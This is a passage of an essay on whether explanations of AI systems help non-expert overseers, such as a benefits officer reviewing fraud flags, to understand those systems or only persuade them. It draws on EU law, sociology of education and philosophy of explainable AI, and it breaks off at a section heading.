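# Explaining AI systems to non-expert overseers: understanding or persuasion?

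## What it means to explain an AI system to someone who cannot check the explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it generally behaves. Many of the people who receive these explanations use them to approve the system's outputs, monitor it in use, or overrule it. Often they cannot check whether an explanation is correct. Researchers disagree about whether the explanations help them understand the system or only make them more willing to believe it.

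For example, a local authority might use a model that scores every incoming benefit claim for signs of fraud and flags those above a threshold. The benefits officer who reviews the flags knows the benefit rules thoroughly but has no technical training. She has never seen the model's code or training data and could not interpret them if she had. Each flag comes with a short written reason, such as "two changes of bank details in three months". She must either accept the flag, which stops payment while investigators look into the claim, or overrule it, in which case the claimant gets paid.

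She can open the file and check whether the bank details changed twice, but she cannot check whether those changes had anything to do with the flag.

### Who the overseers are

The officer is a non-expert overseer, someone who must judge an AI system or its outputs but lacks the knowledge to check them directly. Other examples are the clinician who finds a risk score next to a patient's name, the manager who signs off a hiring tool, the juror who hears that software matched a recording to the defendant's voice, and the paid rater who picks the better of two answers from a language model, whose choice developers may then use to train the model further. The term describes a person's position with respect to one system, not her abilities elsewhere.

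An overseer may lack knowledge of AI (how such models work and how they tend to fail), knowledge of the output's subject, or access to the evidence behind the output. A clinician usually knows the medicine and can examine the patient, but lacks knowledge of AI. A software engineer paid to rate answers about contract law usually understands AI better than the law. A juror may lack all three, since the court decides what evidence the jury sees. The benefits officer knows her subject well, knows little about AI, and sees only part of the evidence, because the model may draw on records from other agencies that she never sees.

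An explanation can supply some of what an overseer needs to check an AI system, but not all of it, so it matters what she lacks. A page on how fraud models go wrong might teach an officer overseeing one some of what she doesn't know about AI, but no explanation, however clear, will let her read a bank record she has no right to open.

### What they receive

An explanation is any account an overseer gets of why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. Five kinds are common enough to need distinguishing.

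| Kind of explanation | What the officer might read | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance scores | "Changes of bank details: +0.31. Length of tenancy: −0.08." | A calculation estimates how far each input pushed the score up or down, often by altering the inputs and recording how the score moves. |
| Counterfactual | "With one change of bank details instead of two, this claim would have passed." | A search finds a small change to the claim that would reverse the output. |
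| Similar examples | "This claim resembles three earlier ones. Investigators found fraud in two." | A search finds past cases that lie close to this one by some measure of similarity. |
| A language model's own stated reasons | "The pattern of account changes suggests an attempt to conceal income." | The model generates a reason in the same way as it generates any other text. |
| Plain-language summary of a model's internals | "A component that responds to unstable addresses was highly active on this claim." | Researchers study the numerical activity inside the model, interpret it, and put the interpretation into words. |

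Importance scores and counterfactuals come from running the model, so they have at least a mechanical connection to it, although two methods of calculating importance can give different scores for the same claim. A language model's stated reasons lack that connection, because nothing in the way the model generates text forces them to match the computation that produced the flag. A summary of internals rests on real measurements, but before it reaches the officer, one or more people have decided what the measurements mean and how to explain them to a lay reader.

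The officer's one-line reason could have any of these origins. A developer might put the largest importance score into a template, or might ask a language model to write something readable about the claim, and the resulting sentences could look identical on her screen.

People want brief explanations, but brevity is part of the difficulty. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concludes that people ask contrastive questions. The officer, for example, wants to know why the model flagged this claim rather than the similar one before it. People also expect the explainer to select one or two causes from the many that contributed, and cognitive biases influence that selection. They find a cause more satisfying than a statistical generalisation.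 Explanation is also social, because explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

These habits are reasonable between colleagues, but they leave a lot of room for error when applied to the fraud model. The model may combine dozens of fields, so any one-line reason omits nearly all of what went into the score, and a person or a program has to choose what to keep. The model has learned statistical associations, which people find unsatisfying as explanations. The officer will be more satisfied with a reason that sounds causal, such as "an attempt to conceal income", even though it describes the model less accurately.

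The model's developers also cannot tell from their own reactions whether the reason works for her. Miller argues that the experts who understand these models best are not well placed to judge what is useful to lay users, and that most work in the field had relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

### Faithful, plausible, understood, believed

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what determined the system's output, and *plausible* if its audience finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and even a faithful one may mislead its reader.

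Suppose the model did rely on the two changes of bank details. In past investigations, claims with several such changes were fraudulent somewhat more often than others, and the model learned to raise their scores, but only when the claimant had also moved house recently. The officer concludes from the reason that this claimant is hiding money. She also concludes that two changes are enough to trigger a flag, so when a claim with two changes arrives unflagged, she assumes the model has missed it. The reason was faithful but incomplete, and she has misunderstood both what it implies about the claimant and how the model will treat the next case.

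Now suppose the model relied mainly on the claimant's postcode, because investigators in earlier years had concentrated on a few housing estates and found most of their fraud there. A language model writes the reasons, and for this claim it gives "declared rent is high relative to income". The officer checks the figures in the file, finds that this is true, and accepts the flag. She has checked conscientiously, but she has learned only that the rent is high, not why the model flagged the claim. If the stated reason had been "postcode", she might well have overruled the flag, and after a few weeks she might have noticed that many of the flags were on the same streets.

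*Comprehension* is what a person can do with an explanation, such as predict the system's behaviour on new cases or spot its errors. *Felt understanding* is the person's sense or rating of having understood. The officer who misread the bank-details reason has high felt understanding but poor comprehension.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into "comprehension", which is knowing *that* something is the case, and "enabledness", which is knowing *how* to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. One of the paper's examples is a short program that prints the lyrics of a counting song about bottles. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that certain lines repeat for as long as a condition holds. One with deep comprehension might notice that the program will print "1 bottles" near the end, and one with deep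 enabledness can rewrite the program to fix this.

Of the two types of understanding that Buschmeier and colleagues describe, enabledness is closer than comprehension to what an overseer needs. In the benefits office, shallow comprehension would be knowing that changes of bank details raise the score, and deep comprehension would include knowing which other factors those changes interact with and why. Shallow enabledness would be a rule of thumb, such as asking for a bank statement whenever the reason mentions an account. Deep enabledness would be being able to look at a flag and recognise that the model has probably got this one wrong. Buschmeier and colleagues hold that the two types depend heavily on each other and that complex actions regularly require some comprehension. They also observe that people do not always need deep understanding, and that an explanation may lead to a false impression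 of understanding or to no understanding at all.

*Persuasion* is a change in willingness to accept an output that does not depend on whether the output is right. If the officer accepts more flags after her office introduces written reasons, the reasons may have helped her or persuaded her. They have helped if she now accepts more of the correct flags and overrules more of the wrong ones. If she accepts more of both, to the same degree, they have persuaded her, and the people whom the model flagged by mistake bear the consequences. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong outputs *overreliance*.

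*Deference* is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without understanding the reasons for it. The officer defers when she accepts a flag because the ministry chose the system and her head of department vouches for it. This can be reasonable, and she no doubt defers to the payment software on arithmetic. But deference can be mistaken for understanding. A written reason may persuade her mainly because it suggests that someone competent has looked into the matter, in which case its content matters little.

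### What the law requires

These distinctions have practical consequences in European law. The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk, and the officer's model is almost certainly one of them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which gives examples for public authorities and companies, includes a system that checks benefit applications and flags some for irregularities or signs of fraud. A human case handler then takes over, but the Commission still counts the system as high-risk because the flags determine who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

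According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk, and a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring it. The degree of human involvement can help to show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but it is hard to describe a tool that influences who gets investigated that way. The EU AI Act requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

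Article 14 sets out what the oversight should consist of. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
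- correctly interpret the output, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt

The words "properly" and "correctly" point to comprehension. An officer who merely felt that she understood, or who had grown comfortable with the flags, would not meet that standard. But the duty is to enable her to understand, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article contains no test of whether she does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to establish compliance.

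*Automation bias in the AI Act* separately criticizes the clause on automation bias, arguing that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A notice about over-reliance on the officer's screen would make her aware of the tendency, but it would not shorten a long queue or stop a supervisor from asking her to justify every flag she overrules and none that she accepts.

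As of October 2026 these duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The duties may apply later to a model already running in a benefits office. SAIG, a website with a timeline of the Act's deadlines, lists 2 August 2030 as the final date for existing systems that public authorities use.

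Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can already demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. She asked how the firm had reached its result, and an Austrian court found that the firm had not told her.

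According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, whoever controls the data must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. It could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not sufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* reports that a detailed description of every step is also insufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

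In the terms used above, the Court wants an explanation that is both faithful and capable of producing comprehension. The phrase "actually applied" rules out the invented reason about rent. The Court also rejected formulas and exhaustive descriptions, which might be perfectly faithful but which the customer could not use. The explanation has to enable her to express her point of view and contest the decision, so feeling that she understands it is not enough.

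The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), read the judgment strictly. In a letter to the trade association for financial services, it warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, that the information must address the individual case, and that firms that don't comply risk a fine. If a firm claims trade secrecy, though, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

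The GDPR right belongs to the person affected, not the officer, and it concerns automated decisions, so a public authority might reply that the right does not apply because its officer makes the decision herself. The Court's earlier ruling in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* weakens that reply. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The ruling concerned a credit agency and a lender, so applying it to a benefits office would need further argument. But an officer who accepts every flag because the reasons sound right is in much the same position as a lender who follows every score.

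### Three views and three questions

Neither Article 14 nor the judgment provides a way to check whether the person given an explanation has understood it. There are three broad views on whether she is likely to understand it.

On one view, an explanation mostly conveys authority. The officer learns whose word to take, as pupils accept a lesson because of the school's standing, which the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron called pedagogic authority. On a second view, an explanation can teach, and a good one lets her predict what the model will do and catch its errors even though she could not have verified the explanation herself. On a third, she needs good grounds for trusting the system, such as a record of its performance or an independent audit, and can do her job without understanding how it works.

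These views differ on three questions. Can people tell when they have understood an explanation, or is the officer's feeling of having understood only weak evidence that they did? Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes, or do they make people more likely to accept its outputs whether right or wrong? And how does training or choosing explanations to win approval affect them, given that the reason an overseer likes best may not be the faithful one?

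## The view that explanation mostly teaches people whom to believe

The strongest case for the first view, that an explanation mostly conveys authority, comes from people who studied schools and universities, where listeners have always had to accept explanations they could not check. They were not writing about AI. Applied to the benefits officer, their argument goes as follows:

1. People credit an explanation because they already accept the standing of the person or institution that gives it.
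2. Once they accept that standing, neither side has much reason to find out how much they have understood.
3. Explaining can therefore go on for years while conveying little content, and its most reliable effect is to teach people who is entitled to be believed.
4. An overseer reading a model's reasons is in much the same position as a pupil listening to a teacher.

If all of this is right, written reasons will lead the officer to defer, and she may well mistake her deference for understanding.

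### Accepting the explainer before the explanation

In *La reproducción* (1979), the Spanish edition of their 1970 book *Reproduction*, Bourdieu and Passeron centre their theory of teaching on pedagogic authority, the institutional standing that makes pupils accept a teacher, and whatever she teaches, as legitimate. A teacher gets this authority from her post, whether or not she is any good. Pupils tend to credit her personally with a competence they would have seen in anyone who held that post.

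Bourdieu and Passeron argue that in real learning, people take in information because they already recognise the speaker's right to give it. Most people would say the reverse, that they listen to someone because they understand what she is saying. On Bourdieu and Passeron's account, a teacher does not have to keep winning over her class, because an institution has given her authority in advance. Advertisers, popularisers of science and healers have to win over their audiences because they lack this authority, and they tend to imitate those who have it, as when an advertisement invokes science.

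The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made a similar observation about science education. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that science students accept theories on the authority of teacher and text, not because of evidence. He did not blame them, since they have no alternative and lack the competence to judge. Physics textbooks include experiments to show students how to use the theory. Kuhn pointed out that if textbook writers had meant these experiments as evidence, they would be guilty of extreme bias, because they leave out rival interpretations and unsolved problems.

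Kuhn thought that this carried over into research. He held that scientists spend most of their careers on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework that their training taught them not to question. He thought science advanced partly because of this, since people who don't keep reopening first principles have time to work on the details. Karl Popper replied in 1970 that such scientists exist but have been badly taught, and he denied that they were typical of good science. The officer is more like the student than the researcher, so the argument depends only on what Kuhn said about training. Popper deplored that kind of training but did not really dispute Kuhn's description of it.

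But Kuhn's students also learn to use the theory they took on trust. A student who has applied Newton's second law to a falling stone learns to write the version for a pendulum, and eventually for arrangements the textbook never mentions. An examiner can confirm this by setting her a new problem. So people can accept an explanation on authority and understand it later, provided they get practice and someone tells them when they are wrong. The officer gets plenty of practice, with a new flag every few minutes, but she rarely learns how the cases turned out, because she usually doesn't see a claim again after she clears it and the payment goes out.

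The claim that authority comes first also needs some adjustment before it applies to the reasons on the officer's screen. Unlike a teacher, a model holds no official post, so in Bourdieu and Passeron's scheme its written reasons are closer to advertisements than to teaching. Their authority has to come from elsewhere, such as the ministry that bought the system, the head of department who vouches for it, or a figure like +0.31 that looks like a measurement. But Bourdieu and Passeron also hold that such messages work only on people already disposed to accept them, and that creating new dispositions takes prolonged teaching. If they are right, a one-line reason cannot make an officer defer unless she was already inclined to. It would persuade a colleague who trusts the department's software but do little for one who remembers the last system that failed. An office could check this by comparing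 how the two respond to the same reasons.

### Why neither side notices how little gets across

On this theory, authority also tends to keep people from asking how much information a lesson has conveyed. As proof, Bourdieu and Passeron point to teaching that continues even though it conveys almost nothing, such as some teaching of literature or, in the extreme case, the initiation rite.

The same two sociologists, working with Monique de Saint Martin, had already tried to measure how much French students understood. They published the results in 1965, and an English translation, *Academic Discourse*, appeared in 1994. They gave arts students a written test of the language that lecturers routinely used. Students had to define abstract words, for instance, and spot words that the researchers had deliberately misused in otherwise ordinary sentences. Many did badly, although they heard such words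 in lectures and used them in their own essays.

The researchers also included a made-up word, *gérophagie*. Some students worked out a definition from its Greek roots, which suggest eating old people, although they could have written that they did not know the word. That is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar term, and this result alone shows only that students will often produce an answer when a university asks for one. But an officer who sees "account volatility" on her screen for the first time may also work out her own definition, and nobody will check whether it is right.

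The researchers thought that lecturers and students kept each other from noticing the problem. A lecturer speaks from a platform and hears no objections, because a student who asked what a word meant would be admitting that he did not belong there. When the student writes an essay, he strings together phrases from the lectures in roughly the right order, vaguely enough that none of them is clearly wrong. The examiner gives him a middling mark. Both blame the student for the vagueness, so neither concludes that the lectures failed to convey the material.

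This explanation is plausible, but the test supports only part of it. A vocabulary test doesn't measure how well students followed a particular lecture. A student who can't define "epistemology" may still follow an argument that uses the word, because the context helps. The researchers also didn't compare these students with others whose lecturers spoke more plainly. They showed that students understood less than lecturers assumed, and inferred the reasons from what they knew of university life. Experiments with fluent and halting lecturers have since tested more directly how far students can be misled by the feeling that they have learned.

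Something similar could easily happen in the benefits office. The officer's supervisor asks why she stopped a payment. She writes "two changes of bank details in three months", and the supervisor, who has seen the phrase many times, signs the form. Both feel they have considered a reason, but the exchange would have gone the same way if the model had actually relied on the claimant's postcode.

The sociologist Basil Bernstein's *Codes, Modalities, and the Process of Cultural Reproduction* (1981) distinguishes two sets of rules that help describe what the officer can and cannot do in such an exchange. People acquire both without anyone stating them. Recognition rules let a person tell what kind of situation she is in and what makes it different from others. Realization rules let her produce what the situation calls for.

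An experiment by his research unit shows how much can depend on reading the situation. The researchers showed sixty children, aged eight and eleven, coloured pictures of familiar foods and asked them to group the ones that seemed to go together. Middle-class children mostly gave general reasons, such as that these foods come from the sea. Children from the lower working class mostly gave reasons from home, such as that this is what mum makes. When the researchers asked for a different grouping, many of the middle-class children switched to reasons from home. Most of the working-class children kept to their earlier reasons, though almost a third had changed their principle by the end. Bernstein concluded that the middle-class children could use both principles and ranked the general one higher. The middle-class children may have guessed what sort of answer an adult with a set of pictures wanted.

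An overseer can also misread the situation. The officer saw "changes of bank details: +0.31" and decided that the claimant was hiding money, mistaking a statement about the model's arithmetic for a finding about the claimant.

In later work Bernstein described the opposite case, pupils who have the recognition rule but lack the realization rule. Such a pupil can recognize the kind of answer the lesson calls for when somebody else gives it, but cannot produce it himself. After a few months the officer may be in this position. She can tell a well-formed reason from a garbled one and quote the right one to her supervisor. But she might be unable to write the reason herself for a claim the model had not yet scored, or to predict which way the score would go. Her office would not discover this if it asked her only whether the reasons were clear.

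Bernstein also thought that knowledge changes when someone recasts it for teaching, which he called recontextualisation. His example was school woodwork, which resembles carpentry. Schools created it by taking sawing and planing out of the building trade, with its apprentices, customers and deadlines, and arranging them into lessons. School physics is likewise selected from physics by people who are mostly not physicists and who have to consider timetables and examinations. So even a pupil who learns everything in the lesson has learned the school's version of the subject.

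The reasons on the officer's screen have also been recast, since a developer may have shown her only the largest importance score, fitted into a template. She could learn every sentence the system can generate without understanding the model. But recasting doesn't always distort. Pupils in woodwork do learn to saw, and a bus map is useful because it leaves out most of the city. The recast version helps the officer if she can use it to anticipate what the model does, and Bernstein's theory doesn't rule that out.

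### What people learn instead

Bourdieu and Passeron use the idea of misrecognition to explain what teaching achieves if pupils take in little of the content. They hold that no group's culture is inherently more worth teaching than another's, and that schools teach the culture of the dominant classes because those classes are dominant. But because the teacher has authority, pupils take whatever she teaches to be worth learning in itself. They misrecognise it, meaning that they accept its legitimacy without seeing where that legitimacy comes from.

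Bourdieu and Passeron make the boldest version of the claim in the scholium to proposition 3.2.2.1.3. They argue that dominant schooling does more to establish the dominant culture as the legitimate one than to pass on its content. If its purpose were to pass on content, they say, it would be hard to explain why it is shortest and least effective for the people lowest in society. Those people do learn that they lack the knowledge that counts. Compulsory schooling teaches them hardly any medicine, but it gets them to recognise professional medicine and law, and to think less of the home remedies, customary rules and craft skills they have mastered. This creates customers for doctors and lawyers.

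Bourdieu and Passeron infer this from a pattern that has a simpler explanation. Schools may be trying to teach content to everyone and doing it badly for children whose homes prepared them less well. Bourdieu and Passeron offer no measurement that would distinguish the two explanations. Knowing that one should see a doctor is also often the most useful thing a person can know about medicine, and teaching people this would not trouble someone who holds the third view, that overseers need good grounds for trust.

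The part about devalued knowledge is more worrying for oversight. The officer knows from years with claimants that people leaving a violent partner often change their address and bank account in the same month. Such knowledge is the main reason for having a person in the job at all. If she learns from written reasons to take the model's way of looking at a claim more seriously than her own, she may stop using that knowledge.

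The philosopher Jacques Rancière went further and argued that explaining causes the incapacity it is meant to remedy. *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987) retells the story of Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher in exile who began lecturing at Louvain in 1818. Many of his students knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. He gave them a bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Telemachus* and told them, through an interpreter, to learn the French text using the translation. When he later asked them to write about it in French, they did far better than he had expected, although he had explained nothing. Rancière concluded that a pupil who receives explanations learns above all that he cannot understand without them, and also that only the explainer can say when he has understood.

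One class of motivated adults, with no comparison group, is weak evidence for so general a claim. Jacotot also gave his students a way to check their guesses, even though he withheld explanation. Whenever they guessed at the meaning of a French sentence, they could look at the translation across the page and see whether they were right. The officer's office gives her explanations without a way to check them. To follow Jacotot's example, it would have to give her a few hundred old claims, with the model's scores and the results of the investigations, and let her work out for herself what affects the scores.

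### Authority that wears out

All of this assumes that the authority lasts. Martín Criado, Alonso Carmona and Castillo Rojas-Marcos (2022), in *Los infortunios de la autoridad pedagógica*, looked for it among students at the social sciences faculty of a Spanish university. Between 2018 and 2021, they conducted 51 interviews and 20 group sessions with students of sociology, social work, social education, and combinations of these with each other or with political science. Other students did the interviewing so that people would speak more freely. The researchers judged the strength of pedagogic authority by how much students criticised, whether they saw bad courses as exceptions or as normal, and whether they complained about the content or only about how lecturers presented it. They also considered how often students missed class and how far they limited their work to what they needed for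 a grade.

Nearly all first-year students spoke of their lecturers with deference, came to class, and believed the syllabus was what they ought to learn. Students near the end of their degrees thought most classes taught them nothing of value, and they ridiculed the staff, often crudely. They also called compulsory attendance an attack on their freedom, while first-years considered it normal.

Bourdieu and Passeron expected teachers' authority to weaken when universities admitted many students from working-class families, and some of the Spanish evidence fits that. Students on the vocational degrees, particularly those from working-class homes with modest school records, valued practical experience over books and had little respect for lecturers who had never worked with a family in difficulty. But authority also collapsed among the keenest and best-read students. One fourth-year student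 described packing up his laptop and walking out when a lecturer said that Marx had divided the classes by salary. Martín Criado and colleagues call this a structural paradox, because pedagogic authority depends on a gap in knowledge between teacher and student, and successful teaching narrows that gap.

They acknowledge only some of their comparison's limits. They studied one faculty, and except for four students whom they interviewed twice, the first-years and final-years were different people. The group sessions encouraged mockery, because the harshest stories got the biggest laughs. No one tested what the students knew. The student who walked out over Marx had refused to read two set books, one after seeing some reviews and the other because he disliked the author's politics. Similarly, an overseer who scorns a model's reasons may not understand them any better than one who believes them.

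Even so, the study is evidence against the idea that explanation reliably makes people defer. It suggests that people keep deferring only while they have no other source of knowledge. The few students who still accepted the lecturers' authority at the end tended to have weak academic skills and little confidence in them, and were often cut off from other students. One had left school at sixteen, entered university at twenty-six, and was working several jobs. An officer is probably more like him than like the student with the laptop if the officer works alone at a screen, hears nothing about outcomes and never compares flags with a colleague.

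The students also kept working. They attended when they had to, memorised what the examination required, passed, and then forgot it. Grades were enough to keep the system going without anyone believing in it. This complicates the evidence for the first view, because an officer may accept nearly every flag without being persuaded of anything, perhaps because she has a long queue and a supervisor who questions only the flags she overrules.

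### From the classroom to the screen

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an adult professional reading a model's reasons resembles a pupil. Bourdieu and Passeron's theory relies mainly on social class. A child's response to school depends on how far the school's culture is from the family's, and the theory gives no obvious equivalent for a trained benefits officer and a fraud model. The officer is paid to judge the model's outputs and has the formal power to reject them, which no pupil has over a lesson. An explanation of the model can also be factually wrong, for example about whether it used the postcode, whereas the question of whether a nation's schools should teach Racine may have no answer apart from who holds power.

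Long before anyone applied the theory to software, Marina Subirats, who introduced the Spanish edition, objected that its general propositions rested on the French school system, with its unusual reverence for high culture. She argued that schools in Spain legitimised the social order much less subtly and less effectively. A theory that fits Spanish schools poorly needs new evidence before it can be trusted to describe a benefits office.

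The closest evidence is *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), which compares three field studies carried out over several years at a large German bank, a plant breeding company, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods multinational. In each, management had given a predictive model a decision that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the model, but they still had to explain its decisions to their clients. Loan consultants explained rejections to customers, seed sorters explained the machine's sorting to the supply chain managers who ship the seed, and recruiters explained the choice of candidates to the senior managers who would interview them. The explanations that the experts received from the system were a page of bullet points at the bank, graphs and feature importance plots at the seed company, and personality scores with a word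 cloud in recruitment.

These explanations mostly did not persuade the experts. A loan consultant could not see how the model had rejected someone with a high income and no debts, and the stated reason, an unstable financial situation, did not help him. A recruiter had no idea why the word cloud contained the words it did. One seed sorter came to think the machine was better than he was, but that was because buyers reported that the seed was good in cases where he had disagreed with the machine. So people who knew the subject well noticed when the reasons made no sense, which is the opposite of what the comparison with pupils would predict. These experts are not a perfect match for the officer, since they could not reject the decisions and had reason to resent a system that had taken over their work.

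Deference appeared at the next step, between the consultants and their customers. The consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold because of inflation. Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*. One consultant told a customer that he must have a negative entry in his credit history, and insisted even after the customer said he had no outstanding debts. Another customer replied, "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best." These customers received an unfaithful explanation of a decision they could not check, from someone whose expertise they respected. Not all of them believed it, and some planned to try another bank, but few argued.

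The seed sorters began in the same way. They attributed the machine's decisions to colour or size, without knowing whether the model had used those criteria. But "colour" did not help the supply chain managers decide which country to send each batch to, so they complained and came back the following week with more questions. The sorters started to study the machine's images and noticed features that seemed to go with late or uneven growth. They ran small research projects to see how those features related to results in the field, and began to go through the images with the managers at weekly meetings. Mayer and colleagues use the term *enhancing* for adding one's own knowledge to the model's output in this way.

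The recruiters faced senior managers who thought they knew more about good candidates than any recruiter did, so the recruiters put the model's output at the front of their presentations, a practice Mayer and colleagues call *showcasing*. The managers were impressed at first, but then they started to ask whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, and why. Over four months the recruiters and the developers redesigned the output, which the researchers call *calibrating*. The new report compared each candidate with high-performing and low-performing employees, described what each score meant, and suggested interview questions about the candidate's weak points.

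Mayer and colleagues attribute most of these differences to two conditions. Experts hid the model's output when clients regarded their expertise as special, and displayed it when clients did not. Explanations improved only where experts met the same clients repeatedly and heard what was missing. Clients at the seed company and in recruitment made better sense of the decisions once the experts adapted their explanations to the clients' questions. Bank customers usually came once and seldom complained, so the consultants had no reason to change their explanations.

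Mayer and colleagues judged the clients' understanding from observation and interviews, without testing it, and they treat making sense of a decision and accepting it as parts of the same success. For an overseer the two need to be separated, as an example from recruitment shows. In one interview, a senior manager had doubts about a candidate's motivation but wanted to hire her, and cited her AI score, which was the highest of all the candidates. He knew how to read the score, which he could not have done a year or two earlier. The report did not show how often people with high scores turned out to be good at the job. Calibrating the report had helped him understand it, and had probably also made him more willing to defer to the model.

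The seed sorters did better because they could check their interpretations of the model's output against plants in a field. Managers at the weekly meetings could also question them. The managers then used the sorters' explanations as proof when buyers complained that seed was poor. Sometimes they told the buyer that he had not looked after the seed properly and refused a refund. The buyer, who had not been at the meetings, was then in much the same position as the customer at the bank.

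## The view that explanation can teach people who cannot check it

The physics students Kuhn describes took Newton's second law on trust and still learned to use it. People who hold the second view think an overseer can do the same. She accepts a simplified account from someone who knows more than she does, tries it on new cases, finds out where it fails, and learns to do things she could not do before. They can agree that she relied on authority at first, but they deny that she has to keep relying on it.

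### Understanding in degrees

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives this view a philosophical basis. He reports that philosophers who study understanding disagree about much but mostly agree that it comes in degrees. A layperson who has learned about drought and average temperatures understands to some extent why wildfires have become more frequent, though a climate scientist understands it better. Students who learn Newtonian mechanics come to understand why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false. Philosophers also agree that the "aha!" feeling is not the same as understanding.

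Fleisher adopts the view that a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regularities in how one thing would change if another did. She grasps the explanation if she accepts it and can use and manipulate the information in it.

Someone who merely defers meets the acceptance requirement but not the ability requirement. The benefits officer partly understands a flag if she can work out from the reason which changes to the claim would have let it through, even if she has not verified the reason herself. Fleisher notes that philosophers generally require some justification as well, but a source with a good record could plausibly supply that.

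### The rationalisation objection

Critics reply that many explanations of AI systems don't contain real causal information. In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues called explanations produced after the fact "fool's gold" and argued that they give people a false impression of understanding the model, or "ersatz understanding".

Fleisher answers them using LIME, a widely used method of calculating feature importance scores. Applied to the officer's flag, it would work roughly like this:

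1. LIME makes many altered copies of the claim, for example with a different rent or one fewer change of bank details.
2. The fraud model scores every copy.
3. LIME fits a simple linear equation to those scores, giving most weight to the copies that are closest to the original claim.
4. The officer sees the factors that have the largest weights in the equation.

So the scores on her screen describe the linear equation, and she has to infer from them what the fraud model did. Fleisher thinks the strongest form of the objection is that the equation computes something different from the model and sometimes gives different answers, and that an explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide significant understanding.

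He accepts that LIME has both defects. If a simple equation reproduced the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. But he denies that the conclusion follows, because scientific models often have the same defects and people still learn from them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature by treating the molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists have explained why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours using a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually.

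Fleisher argues that these falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations, help people understand. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can also set a factor's influence to zero to show that it hardly matters, or leave out real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest. He thinks LIME's simplifications do all of this. In one well-known example, a classifier was good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs, and LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. Anyone who saw that result could predict, without knowing how a neural network works, that the classifier would probably mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

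The officer could learn something just as useful from an importance score that ranked "postcode" as the main factor. She knows enough about the subject to recognise this as a fault, even though she could not have found it herself.

Fleisher's reply therefore refutes the claim that explanations of this kind can never teach. It gives less reason to think they can teach a reader who cannot see where the simplification fails. Scientists know when the ideal gas law is roughly accurate. Fleisher also says that setting a factor to zero works as a signal because any competent user will recognise that the value is deliberately false. The officer is not competent in this sense, because if "recent change of address" is missing from her screen, she cannot tell whether it had no influence on the score, had none on similar claims, or did not fit in the template.

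Suppose the fraud model adds 0.15 to a claim's score for each change of bank details if the claimant has moved house in the past year, and adds nothing otherwise. This claimant has moved, and if most of the altered copies near her claim keep the recent move, LIME will give each change of bank details a weight close to 0.15, which is about right for her. The right weight for a claimant who has not moved is zero, but the officer applied the same explanation to such a claimant and expected a flag that never appeared. To avoid this mistake, the officer would need someone to explain the limits of the explanation, or enough practice with feedback to discover them.

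Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that some can be manipulated. He regards these as problems for a young field to solve. In the meantime, the officer sees only one method's result and does not know whether another would have contradicted it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. LIME is designed only to match outputs, and only for inputs close to one case. That may be enough for an officer who wants to predict ordinary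 flags. She would need the mechanism more if her department started using the model on a new benefit, because an equation that used to match the model's outputs might no longer do so.

### Making sense of an idea and believing it

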